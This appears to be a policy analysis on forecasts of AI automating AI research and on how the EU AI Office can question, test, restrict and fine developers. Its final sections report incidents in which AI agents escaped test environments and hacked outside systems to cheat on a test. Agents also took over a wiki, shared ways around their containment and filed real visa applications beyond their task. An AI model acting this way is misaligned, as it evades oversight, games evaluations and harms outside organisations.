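| Uplift per point | How much more each added point on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | The feedback loop between AI and AI research, assuming better software alone can sustain it | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | Only those simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 |

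The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes the effect of automation speeding up further automation, which the simpler methods mostly leave out. It also tends to assume that AI already chooses experiments about as well as a typical human researcher. Also requiring the factor to have been 1.2 in May 2026 moved the model's dates later, because that history suggests slower growth than the model usually produces.

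The authors concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027 and that Top-Expert-Dominating AI has a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress among them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The authors also calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although most measurable progress has lagged behind it. Both can be true because a model with middling test scores may still greatly help researchers.

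Most of the estimates in the table point to 2027, but the six methods share much of their evidence. They rely on METR's estimate, on data that Anthropic published about itself, or on reports from Anthropic's employees. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be a temporary burst, most of these dates will move together.

### Can the November forecast bear this much weight?

Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The claim that nothing is holding progress back is therefore among the hardest to verify and one of the most important for forecasts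 beyond the next few months.

There are still some reasons to trust METR. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR depends on companies' goodwill for future access, which would give it a motive to please Anthropic, but it found a larger acceleration than Anthropic had publicly claimed.

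The private evidence that has become public also points towards faster progress. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. It also reports that METR calculated from this version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

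The benchmark estimate itself is less certain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and it drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the true figure were 1.4 and AI still accounted for 80% of the change, AI's own contribution would be a factor of about 1.3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year, so there would be much less reason to move any forecast.

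Part of the acceleration could also be a one-off jump. Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, called Mythos, in 2026, and bigger models tend to score higher. Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing a single step up with Mythos and no change in the trend, but he thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. The pseudonymous forum user dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. Forecasters can extend a steeper slope into later years, but not a jump, because a company can't repeat one every few months.

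The benchmarks consist of tasks that a computer can grade, which are also the easiest tasks for AI companies to train models on. They miss much of research, such as deciding which problem deserves six months of work, because it is harder to grade. METR says its results may not carry over to these "messy" tasks. Its newer work, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), does not remove this doubt, since it found that the abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

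Employees' own estimates add little. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff said AI made them as much as 12 times more productive, which is close to Cotra's 10, but METR gave those answers little weight because people had hardly thought about them. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and question framing, and noted that people judge such things poorly. Output counts are no more reliable. Anthropic found that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and said that this almost certainly overstated the real gain. The forecasters point out that a steady bias would affect the level of the estimates more than their growth, but enthusiasm may well grow as the tools improve, so the bias may not be steady.

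The AI Futures Project published its update five days after METR's assessment. It said it had rushed the work because the topic was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors but these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. It had also not worked out why its previous model had been so wrong. Forecasters who have just been badly surprised and don't yet know why should probably be less confident than a range of 35–65% suggests. The group wants companies to pause or slow down, but its record gives little support to readers who suspect that this is why its dates are early. It had similar worries in December 2025, when it published much later dates.

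Finally, the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In August the forecasters stated this condition more strongly, saying development would have to go as fast as is technically feasible. That condition may not hold. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported giving independent evaluators employee-like access. METR nevertheless found Anthropic moving at about double its old speed in October. If companies or governments impose a slowdown, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive years later even if the forecasters judged the technology correctly.

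METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, and fair evidence that AI is a large part of the reason. It is weaker evidence for a particular date, because the growth rate is uncertain and small changes in it add up quickly over a year. A reasonable central guess for a Superhuman AI Researcher at full speed is now 2027, though 2028 or later would not be surprising.

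### What other forecasters expect

Several well-known forecasters also moved their dates after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. These revisions all respond to the same document, so they are not independent confirmations. People are also more likely to announce a changed forecast than an unchanged one.

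In April, before METR's team arrived at Anthropic, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, looked for an acceleration in four measures of AI capability. It compared how well different curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The result makes METR's basic finding more believable, but it also shows that progress can speed up because people find a better training method, and such a gain need not compound as the forecasts for 2027 require.

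In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), whose toy model appears in the table above, now expects companies to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because AI is already better at research and improving faster than he had realised. His main doubt is whether progress would then compound, accelerating all the way to superintelligence. For that to happen, more capable AI must supply much more research labour, that labour must produce results without a matching increase in computing power, and the results must make AI more capable again.

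METR's evidence mostly concerns the supply of labour. It also counts against the view, common among economists, that extra labour would not help at all if computing power were fixed, since progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. But researchers could still run short of computing power for experiments once AI supplies far more ideas than they can test. Davidson says he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. Even without a runaway loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and he does not think society could cope with that.

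Surveys of the wider field have given much later dates, though the best-known one dates from late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers on when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% point at 2060. The respondents know the field but are not practised forecasters, and they answered before AI did much research of its own. Still, their answers show that researchers saw a low but not negligible chance of arrival by 2027 well before the AI Futures Project wrote its scenario.

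Another objection is that fast progress in AI may still change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected even powerful AI to take decades to transform the economy. They revisited the question with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, dated 10 November 2026, the same day as the AI Futures Project's update. In the newer paper, they call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, without assuming that this ends in superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on capability. A hospital that buys a system able to diagnose patients still has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

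They also see a widening gap between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. METR's estimate mainly covers tasks with checkable answers, so a model could do well on benchmarks and still be unable to run a research programme. This gap is the strongest reason to doubt that the extrapolations will hold.

The argument about slow institutions applies less well to AI companies. Anthropic can use a new model in its own research without first persuading thousands of cautious customers. AI could take a decade to change hospitals or courts but only months to change AI research. If AI spreads slowly, there would be time for the institutional reform and more resilient society that Kapoor and his colleagues call for. The slow spread would be less help to a regulator whose job is to notice new capabilities when they first appear.

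### Fixed legal dates and moving forecasts

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecast for the Automated Coder earlier by about two years. The EU took most of that period to pass the Digital Omnibus, which was quick for the EU. If lawmakers had started in December to match the AI Act's dates to the group's forecasts, those forecasts would have moved by about two years before the new dates became law.

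The Commission's first compulsory report on the AI Office's powers is due by 2 August 2028. In December 2025, Kokotajlo did not expect even an Automated Coder until more than a year after that date, so the EU would have had some time to act on the findings. Under his August forecast, the report would come nine months after the Automated Coder, and under his November forecast it would probably come after a Superhuman AI Researcher as well.

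Changing the rules' dates to match the forecasts would not have worked much better. If a government had rushed its rules forward after reading *AI 2027* in April 2025, the same forecasters would have told it eight months later that it probably had several more years. Companies need stable dates to prepare for, and nobody would take the dates seriously for long if a legislature changed them with every forecast.

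Duties triggered by events avoid some of this trouble. Providers must notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, whatever year that happens. The dates for building up a regulator cannot depend on events in this way, because hiring specialists and learning to test models takes time regardless of the forecasts.

The median is probably the wrong number to use for that kind of preparation. In August the three authors' medians for the Automated Coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, a spread of more than two years. But Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead both gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June 2027. All three forecasts would therefore have given a regulator preparing for a one-in-ten risk almost the same deadline, in the first half of 2027.

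## How long would it take to get from a question to a fine or a ban?

The Commission's powers work at very different speeds, so what it could do by the first half of 2027 depends on which one it uses. It can demand documents from a developer and have them within weeks. In an emergency, it could order a model off the EU market almost as quickly. A fine would take much longer. In comparable cases under other EU laws, the Commission took between 13 months and two years to impose a fine after opening a formal case.

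The European Commission can question a company, test its models, order changes to a model or its withdrawal, and impose a fine. It does not have to use these powers in that order. Under the Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the detailed procedure, it can question a company and test its models before it opens "proceedings", the formal case that may end in a fine.

### Requests for information

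*Article 91*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the Commission ask providers for the documents they must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. The Commission can also send a request on behalf of the Scientific Panel. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. Lawyers may reply for a company, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

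Neither the Act nor the Implementing Regulation sets a minimum or maximum time for an answer. The Commission chooses the deadline case by case. A company can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation.

The Commission can set short deadlines when it thinks a matter is urgent. In October 2023, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it gave the social network X six days to answer its most pressing questions and 19 days to answer the rest. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

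Officials then have to understand the answers, which can take longer than getting them. In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about AI agents that had broken out of test environments. It was still assessing the replies in early December, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Testing a model

If a company's answers are not enough to show whether it complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel. For these, the AI Office does not have to show that earlier answers were insufficient. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives.

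The Implementing Regulation lets the Commission demand much more than a customer account, including access to the source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model. Its access may include everything the developer's employees can use, which could include versions without the filters that stop the public product from answering dangerous questions.

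The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could learn which tests the regulator runs and prepare its next model for them. The decision requesting access can specify how fast the model must respond, so that the company cannot grant access while making the tests impractically slow.

Before the rules became final, AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to employee-level access, PPC Land (2026) reported. It called this an "inconsistent, provider-dependent standard" because companies give their staff different levels of access, and it wanted access limited to what was necessary and proportionate. It also objected that companies could not contest the terms before they had to comply. The final text keeps employee-level access but requires it to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". That leaves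 companies some room to argue, but the Commission makes the initial decision.

An evaluation can continue over time. The Implementing Regulation provides for companies to share information in real time or close to it, through a direct software connection. The Commission decides how this works and how long it lasts, and may invite the company to suggest another method. A live connection could show a change in a model's behaviour far sooner than a document that the company updates every few months. However, the provision only governs how companies transmit information, so the Commission would still have to justify its demand for that information under Article 91 or 92.

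The AI Office can use outside experts for the tests. It can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly or keep a standing list of approved experts, which avoids a new selection procedure for every case. It must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the developer, or with any other provider, during at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it could rule out some of the people who know frontier models best, since many of them gained their knowledge by working with AI companies.

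No one knows yet how long a compulsory evaluation would take. METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic took a small team eleven weeks, and the company had agreed to take part. The Commission would also have to consult the Board, write the decision on access and arrange secure handling of the model. Two to four months seems realistic for a serious evaluation if the company cooperates, but a company that disputed every request could prolong it.

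### Dialogue and binding commitments

The AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with a company before requesting information, access to a model or corrective measures. This is a formal version of the working-level talks it held before August 2026. Before an evaluation, for example, the Office can ask about the company's internal model testing and safeguards.

The dialogue is optional and has no time limit. That helps a company that wants to fix a problem, but another company could use months of meetings to delay a decision. The Commission does not lose its chance to impose a fine in the meantime, because inviting a company to a structured dialogue restarts the limitation period, the time within which the Commission must act.

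A company whose model carries systemic risk can use the dialogue to offer commitments, such as delaying a risky feature until it has better safeguards. *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, allows the Commission to make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct, with no finding that they broke the law.

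Commitments are probably the quickest way to change a developer's behaviour without an emergency order, but Article 101, which covers fines, does not separately list breaking a commitment as a reason for a fine. The Implementing Regulation instead allows the Commission to reopen proceedings when a company breaks a commitment, so the developer might face a new case rather than an automatic penalty.

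### Orders to change or withdraw a model

Measures under Article 93 are formally "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The Commission can request that a provider meet its duties under Article 53, such as those on documentation and copyright, or Article 54, which requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. It can also request that a provider take safety measures, or that it restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

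Before ordering safety measures, the Commission must evaluate the model and find "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The text sets no such condition for ordering a model's withdrawal, only the general requirement that measures be necessary and appropriate. The procedure for ordering a withdrawal is therefore simpler than the one for ordering better safeguards. But a court would probably expect strong evidence for a withdrawal, so the Commission would often want an evaluation anyway.

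A company normally has a right to be heard before such an order. The AI Act gives providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's regulation on product supervision (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) gives a company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent, and requires the authority to state the exact grounds for its decision. If the Commission already had the evidence, it could therefore order a withdrawal after little more than two weeks.

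On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

A withdrawal would work well for a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the company could block EU customers, but badly for one that people have downloaded, since nobody can collect all the copies. The developer could also still use the model in its own offices outside the EU. The Act's only penalty for refusing to obey a withdrawal order is a fine with the same ceiling as for any other breach.

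### Emergency orders

The Implementing Regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Commission must show that the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. It also needs a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence at first sight suggests the company broke the law.

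A dangerous capability alone is therefore not enough for interim measures. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help people make biological weapons, tells the AI Office and appears to have met all its duties. The Commission would struggle to use interim measures and would have to use Article 93 instead. If the same developer had skipped the risk assessment, the Commission could use either route.

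Companies might also challenge the legal basis of interim measures. The power appears in the Implementing Regulation but not in Articles 91 to 93 or Article 101 of the Act. Parliament and the member states authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for cases that may end in fines. A developer could argue that a power to keep its product off the market goes beyond procedural detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows withdrawals, so the new rule only deals with their timing. Its position would be safer if it relied on both Article 93 and the Implementing Regulation.

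### What a fine can cost

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition, sets a single maximum fine of 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to developers with a turnover above €500 million. Below that, the limit is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

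The same ceiling applies when a company refuses to answer a request, gives a misleading answer, denies access to a model or ignores an ordered measure. Some commentary gets this wrong. Christoph, for example, gives a maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refused information and denied access. That figure probably comes from Article 99 of the Act, where it applies to misleading answers to national authorities. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the correct maximum is €600 million rather than €200 million.

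The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made in a structured dialogue or under the Code of Practice. Fines may be far below the ceiling. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the market power of large technology companies, allows fines of up to 10% of turnover, but the Commission's first two under that law, against Apple and Meta, were each well below 1%.

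The AI Act also does not clearly let the Commission charge a company more for each day it fails to comply. Other EU laws allow this through periodic penalty payments. Article 101 mentions such payments in its rules for calculating a penalty, but it does not expressly give the Commission the power to impose them and sets no rate. A company may therefore have little more to lose by withholding an answer for another month.

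### The steps before a fine

Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. The Implementing Regulation gives the company at least 21 days to reply, up from 14 in an earlier draft. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence, and the Commission can ignore anything that arrives late.

The company can also see the Commission's file once it has the preliminary findings. It receives the documents the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they are not allowed to share it with the company. Neither the company nor its advisers can see internal papers of the Commission and the AI Board.

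This arrangement should save time. A file on an AI developer might contain a rival's test results or complaints from companies that build on the developer's models. Arguing over redactions in each document could take months, but outside lawyers can read everything in the meantime. Some deadlines are also short, such as the one week a company has to object to the disclosure of its information.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach is a continuing one, from the day it ends. A request for information or access, or the opening of proceedings, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. Time spent in court does not count. Once a fine is final, the Commission has another five years to collect it. The Commission is therefore unlikely to lose an AI case by running out of time.

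The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company gave misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. The second reason could be useful because a developer can greatly improve a model after the Commission closes the case.

### Breaches from before August 2026

The Commission can almost certainly fine a breach that began during the year without enforcement and continued after 2 August 2026. The company could argue that only the period after that date should count towards the length of the breach, but even if that argument succeeded, it would only reduce the fine.

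A breach that ended before August 2026 is much harder to fine, and a court would probably side with the company. The power to fine did not yet apply, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of an offence. EU courts have applied this principle to large competition fines. The Commission could argue that the duties were already binding, that companies knew fines were coming, and that the five-year limitation period contains no exception for the year before August 2026. But a limitation period only limits how long the Commission can use a power it already has.

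This could affect one of the first cases. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, so the breach came before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined whether OpenAI's assessment of such risks was still inadequate after 2 August.

The Commission can still ask about events before its power to request information began. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* gives the start date as 2 August 2026, but the article does not limit requests to later events. If a company gave a misleading answer in October 2026 about a test it ran that March, the answer would be a new breach, and the Commission could fine the company for it.

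### How long similar cases took

The Commission has never fined an AI developer under the AI Act, so its cases under other laws are the best guide. The table lists these cases and shows when each would end if the Commission started it on 15 January 2027 and worked at the same pace.

| Case | Start | Outcome | Time | Same pace from 15 January 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok, Digital Services Act | 22 April 2024 | Binding commitments on 5 August 2024 | 105 days | 30 April 2027 |
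| Broadcom, competition law | 26 June 2019 | Interim measures on 16 October 2019 | 112 days | 7 May 2027 |
| Facebook, merger rules | 20 December 2016 | €110 million fine on 18 May 2017 | 149 days | 13 June 2027 |
| Apple and Meta, Digital Markets Act | 25 March 2024 | €500 million and €200 million fines on 23 April 2025 | 394 days | 13 February 2028 |
| X, Digital Services Act | 18 December 2023 | €120 million fine on 5 December 2025 | 718 days | 2 January 2029 |

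The case against X under the Digital Services Act is the closest match because that law, like the AI Act, makes companies assess and reduce large-scale risks, and the Commission enforces both laws itself. *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026) gives the dates of the case. The case led to the first non-compliance decision under the law, according to PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025), and the first case under a new law tends to be slow because officials and lawyers argue over what each clause means.

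After those two years, the Commission fined X over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but the hardest part of the investigation, into illegal content, continued. A missing archive is easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. Under the AI Act, the Commission could likewise prove quickly that a company had failed to publish a training-data summary, but might need years to prove that it had tested a model badly.

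The cases against Apple and Meta were faster, partly because the Commission must aim for a decision within 12 months under the Digital Markets Act. The AI Act has no such target. The Digital Markets Act's rules are also fairly specific, such as the requirement to let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. There is much more room to dispute whether an evaluation of an AI model was "state of the art".

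The minimum of 21 days to answer preliminary findings has little effect on the total. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings after about seven months and took another 17 to reach a decision. With Apple and Meta, it took about three months to issue the findings and ten more to impose the fines. After the preliminary findings, officials have to answer the company's defence and write a decision that will withstand a court challenge. They may also face political pressure. PBS reported that the fine against X risked renewing tensions with Washington over free speech, and most of the leading AI developers are American too.

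These figures probably make the Commission look faster than it is, because they include only finished cases. Some other cases it opened under the Digital Services Act in early 2024 had not led to a fine by the time it fined X. For a dispute over the quality of a risk assessment, two years is a better guess than 13 months.

A fine for a false or missing answer could come sooner. The Commission fined Facebook, now Meta, five months after formally accusing it of giving misleading information about its takeover of WhatsApp. Facebook cooperated, and the five months do not include the Commission's earlier inquiries. Still, the Commission had to prove only what the company had said and known. It could do the same with an AI developer without first establishing how dangerous a model is.

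Emergency action has a mixed record. Two days after the Commission threatened interim measures, TikTok suspended a programme that paid people to watch videos, and it later made a binding commitment not to bring it back. Broadcom, a chipmaker, resisted, and the Commission took 16 weeks to order interim measures, its first in a competition case for 18 years. An AI developer could thus change course within days if it gave way, but one that fought could probably keep selling its model for several weeks or months, unless the Commission moved much faster than it did with Broadcom.

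### A case opened in January 2027

The Commission could open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg, as Stanciuc reports. If those proceedings took as long as the Apple, Meta and X cases, a fine would follow between about February 2028 and January 2029. That would be 16 to 27 months after the requests for information in October 2026.

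Developers would probably have replaced the models long before then. At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, a fine in 2028 would concern a model several generations old. The fine could still change how the company assesses its newer models, and the investigation might do so sooner. Christoph argues that online platforms took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission open cases, even though none of the early cases led to a fine within a year.

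A company that is fined can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce the fine, though the court can also increase it. Google fought a competition fine from June 2017 until it lost in September 2024. A similar dispute over a fine imposed in 2028 could last into the 2030s. An order to withdraw a model would normally take effect despite a lawsuit, unless the company persuaded a judge to suspend it.

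## What has the AI Office learned and done so far?

By 6 December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI companies and had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about models that broke into other organisations' systems. It had not publicly used its other powers, such as compulsory evaluations, proceedings, interim measures and fines.

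In the year before August, the AI Office gathered whatever information companies were willing to give it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about serious incidents before announcing them publicly. Other companies ignored its informal questions, and Commission officials spent part of the spring trying to get access to one of the world's most capable models.

### A year of voluntary cooperation

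Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office received notifications of models with systemic risk and held technical compliance dialogues with companies. Little about either is public, so outsiders cannot tell how many notifications arrived or whether every developer that crossed the compute threshold sent one in time. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the supervision "very cooperative". This is praise, since his clients benefit from a gentle regulator, but it doesn't show how much the officials learned.

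The training-data summary is the only document that every provider must publish, so it is the best public evidence of how seriously companies took their duties that year. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, leading commercial developers had described their data only in broad terms by January 2026, while open-source providers such as Hugging Face had published detailed summaries. The Commission said it was willing to impose fines if necessary, but was still working out which newer models the duty covered.

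The gaps remained when enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries to assess, but another 20, about a third of those it expected, were missing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some companies had also failed to answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

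After a year of friendly reminders, some companies still had not published their training-data summaries, and it would be surprising if every company had done better on the duties that outsiders could not check. However, a company could neglect its summary and still test its models carefully for dangerous abilities. Developers also have a particular reason to be vague about data, because rights holders could use the details in court.

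### Getting access to Mythos

In the spring of 2026, European officials worried about what Anthropic's Mythos models could do in cyberattacks, but the Commission could not yet demand access to them and had to ask. By 11 May, officials had met Anthropic four or five times without receiving an offer to inspect or run its models, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier called the exchanges good but said they were "not at a stage where we can speculate on potential access", the American radio station KFGO reported.

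OpenAI had meanwhile offered access without being asked. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company, wrote to the Commission about a new model that could find and exploit weaknesses in cyber defences. The company was also contacting member states. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Anthropic's competitors were positioning themselves as alternatives while the EU was unsure of getting access. OpenAI's offer was therefore at least partly a sales effort, and a regulator cannot count on companies always having that motive.

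The Commission had not decided who would use the access. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that Regnier named three candidates: the AI Office, the Commission department it belongs to, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to learn more about Mythos and ask Anthropic to make it available in the EU, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). In June the US government temporarily blocked Mythos 5, so for a time European access depended on Washington as well as Anthropic.

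Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA had access to both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing them. That was four months after Regnier's comments in May and less than six weeks after the Commission gained the power to demand access. There is no public sign that the Commission used this power. Its existence may have made Anthropic more willing to give access, but Anthropic may equally have agreed for its own reasons.

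The result was good for the EU, but only partly for the AI Office. ENISA's job is to help protect networks and software. Its tests could show how well a model attacks them, but need not cover whether a model would evade its developer's control or could do AI research by itself. Those abilities matter most for the forecasts of 2027, and the AI Office would probably have to arrange separate tests of them.

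### What companies reported about the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. Hugging Face found the first intrusion itself. According to the German broadcaster DW, it wrote in a blog post that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack, and it suspected that the agent came from a leading AI company. About a week later, OpenAI said the agent was its own.

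The models involved had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells in Europe, but the company said an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. No customer data was stolen, and both companies strengthened their safeguards afterwards. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

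On 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission of these cases "bilaterally before they become public", according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies were still sending information then, and the Commission had not decided whether to follow up formally. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the AI Act, which suggests that the company considered the notification more than a courtesy.

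The officials did not give dates, so it is hard to judge how early the warnings were. Hugging Face published its account of the intrusion before OpenAI named itself. If OpenAI contacted the Commission only shortly before its announcement, officials could have read about an attack by an unknown AI agent several days before they learned whose agent it was.

Even then, they depended heavily on the account of the company responsible for the incident. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, written for a group of small technology firms, points out that almost everything known about the incident came from that company. Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report it, because the models were in testing. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, while Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the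 breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

In the next case, outside researchers revealed on 4 September that thousands of OpenAI's agents had taken over DSEwiki, a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. The agents left about 18,000 messages there over two months in the spring. They swapped answers to test questions and shared ways around the restrictions meant to contain them, according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day. On 7 September, Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report about it and had seen "many losses of control recently".

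He would not say when the report had arrived. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before confirming it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If the company reported the takeover soon after finding out, the system worked reasonably well, though the public didn't hear about it. If it reported only because the researchers were about to publish, the AI Office learned of the takeover months late.

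It is also unclear which deadline applied. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown that they did measurable harm. A company could therefore argue that neither deadline applied, even though a large group of AI agents had escaped its control for two months. OpenAI filed a report anyway and promised its own framework for disclosing such events.

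| Incident | How the public learned of it | What the companies told the EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's blog in July, then OpenAI about a week later | OpenAI informed the Commission before its own announcement |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic's announcement on 30 July | Anthropic informed the Commission beforehand |
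| OpenAI agents take over DSEwiki in the spring | Outside researchers on 4 September | OpenAI filed an incident report; date undisclosed |
| OpenAI agents attack RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May | Outside researchers on 11 September | Unclear |
| A Claude model files US visa applications in May and August | Anthropic's announcement in October | Unclear |

In the visa case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic itself told the US government. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and began to design a process for reporting them. The EU already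 had a legal duty to report incidents and a template for doing so, which the Commission had published in November 2025.

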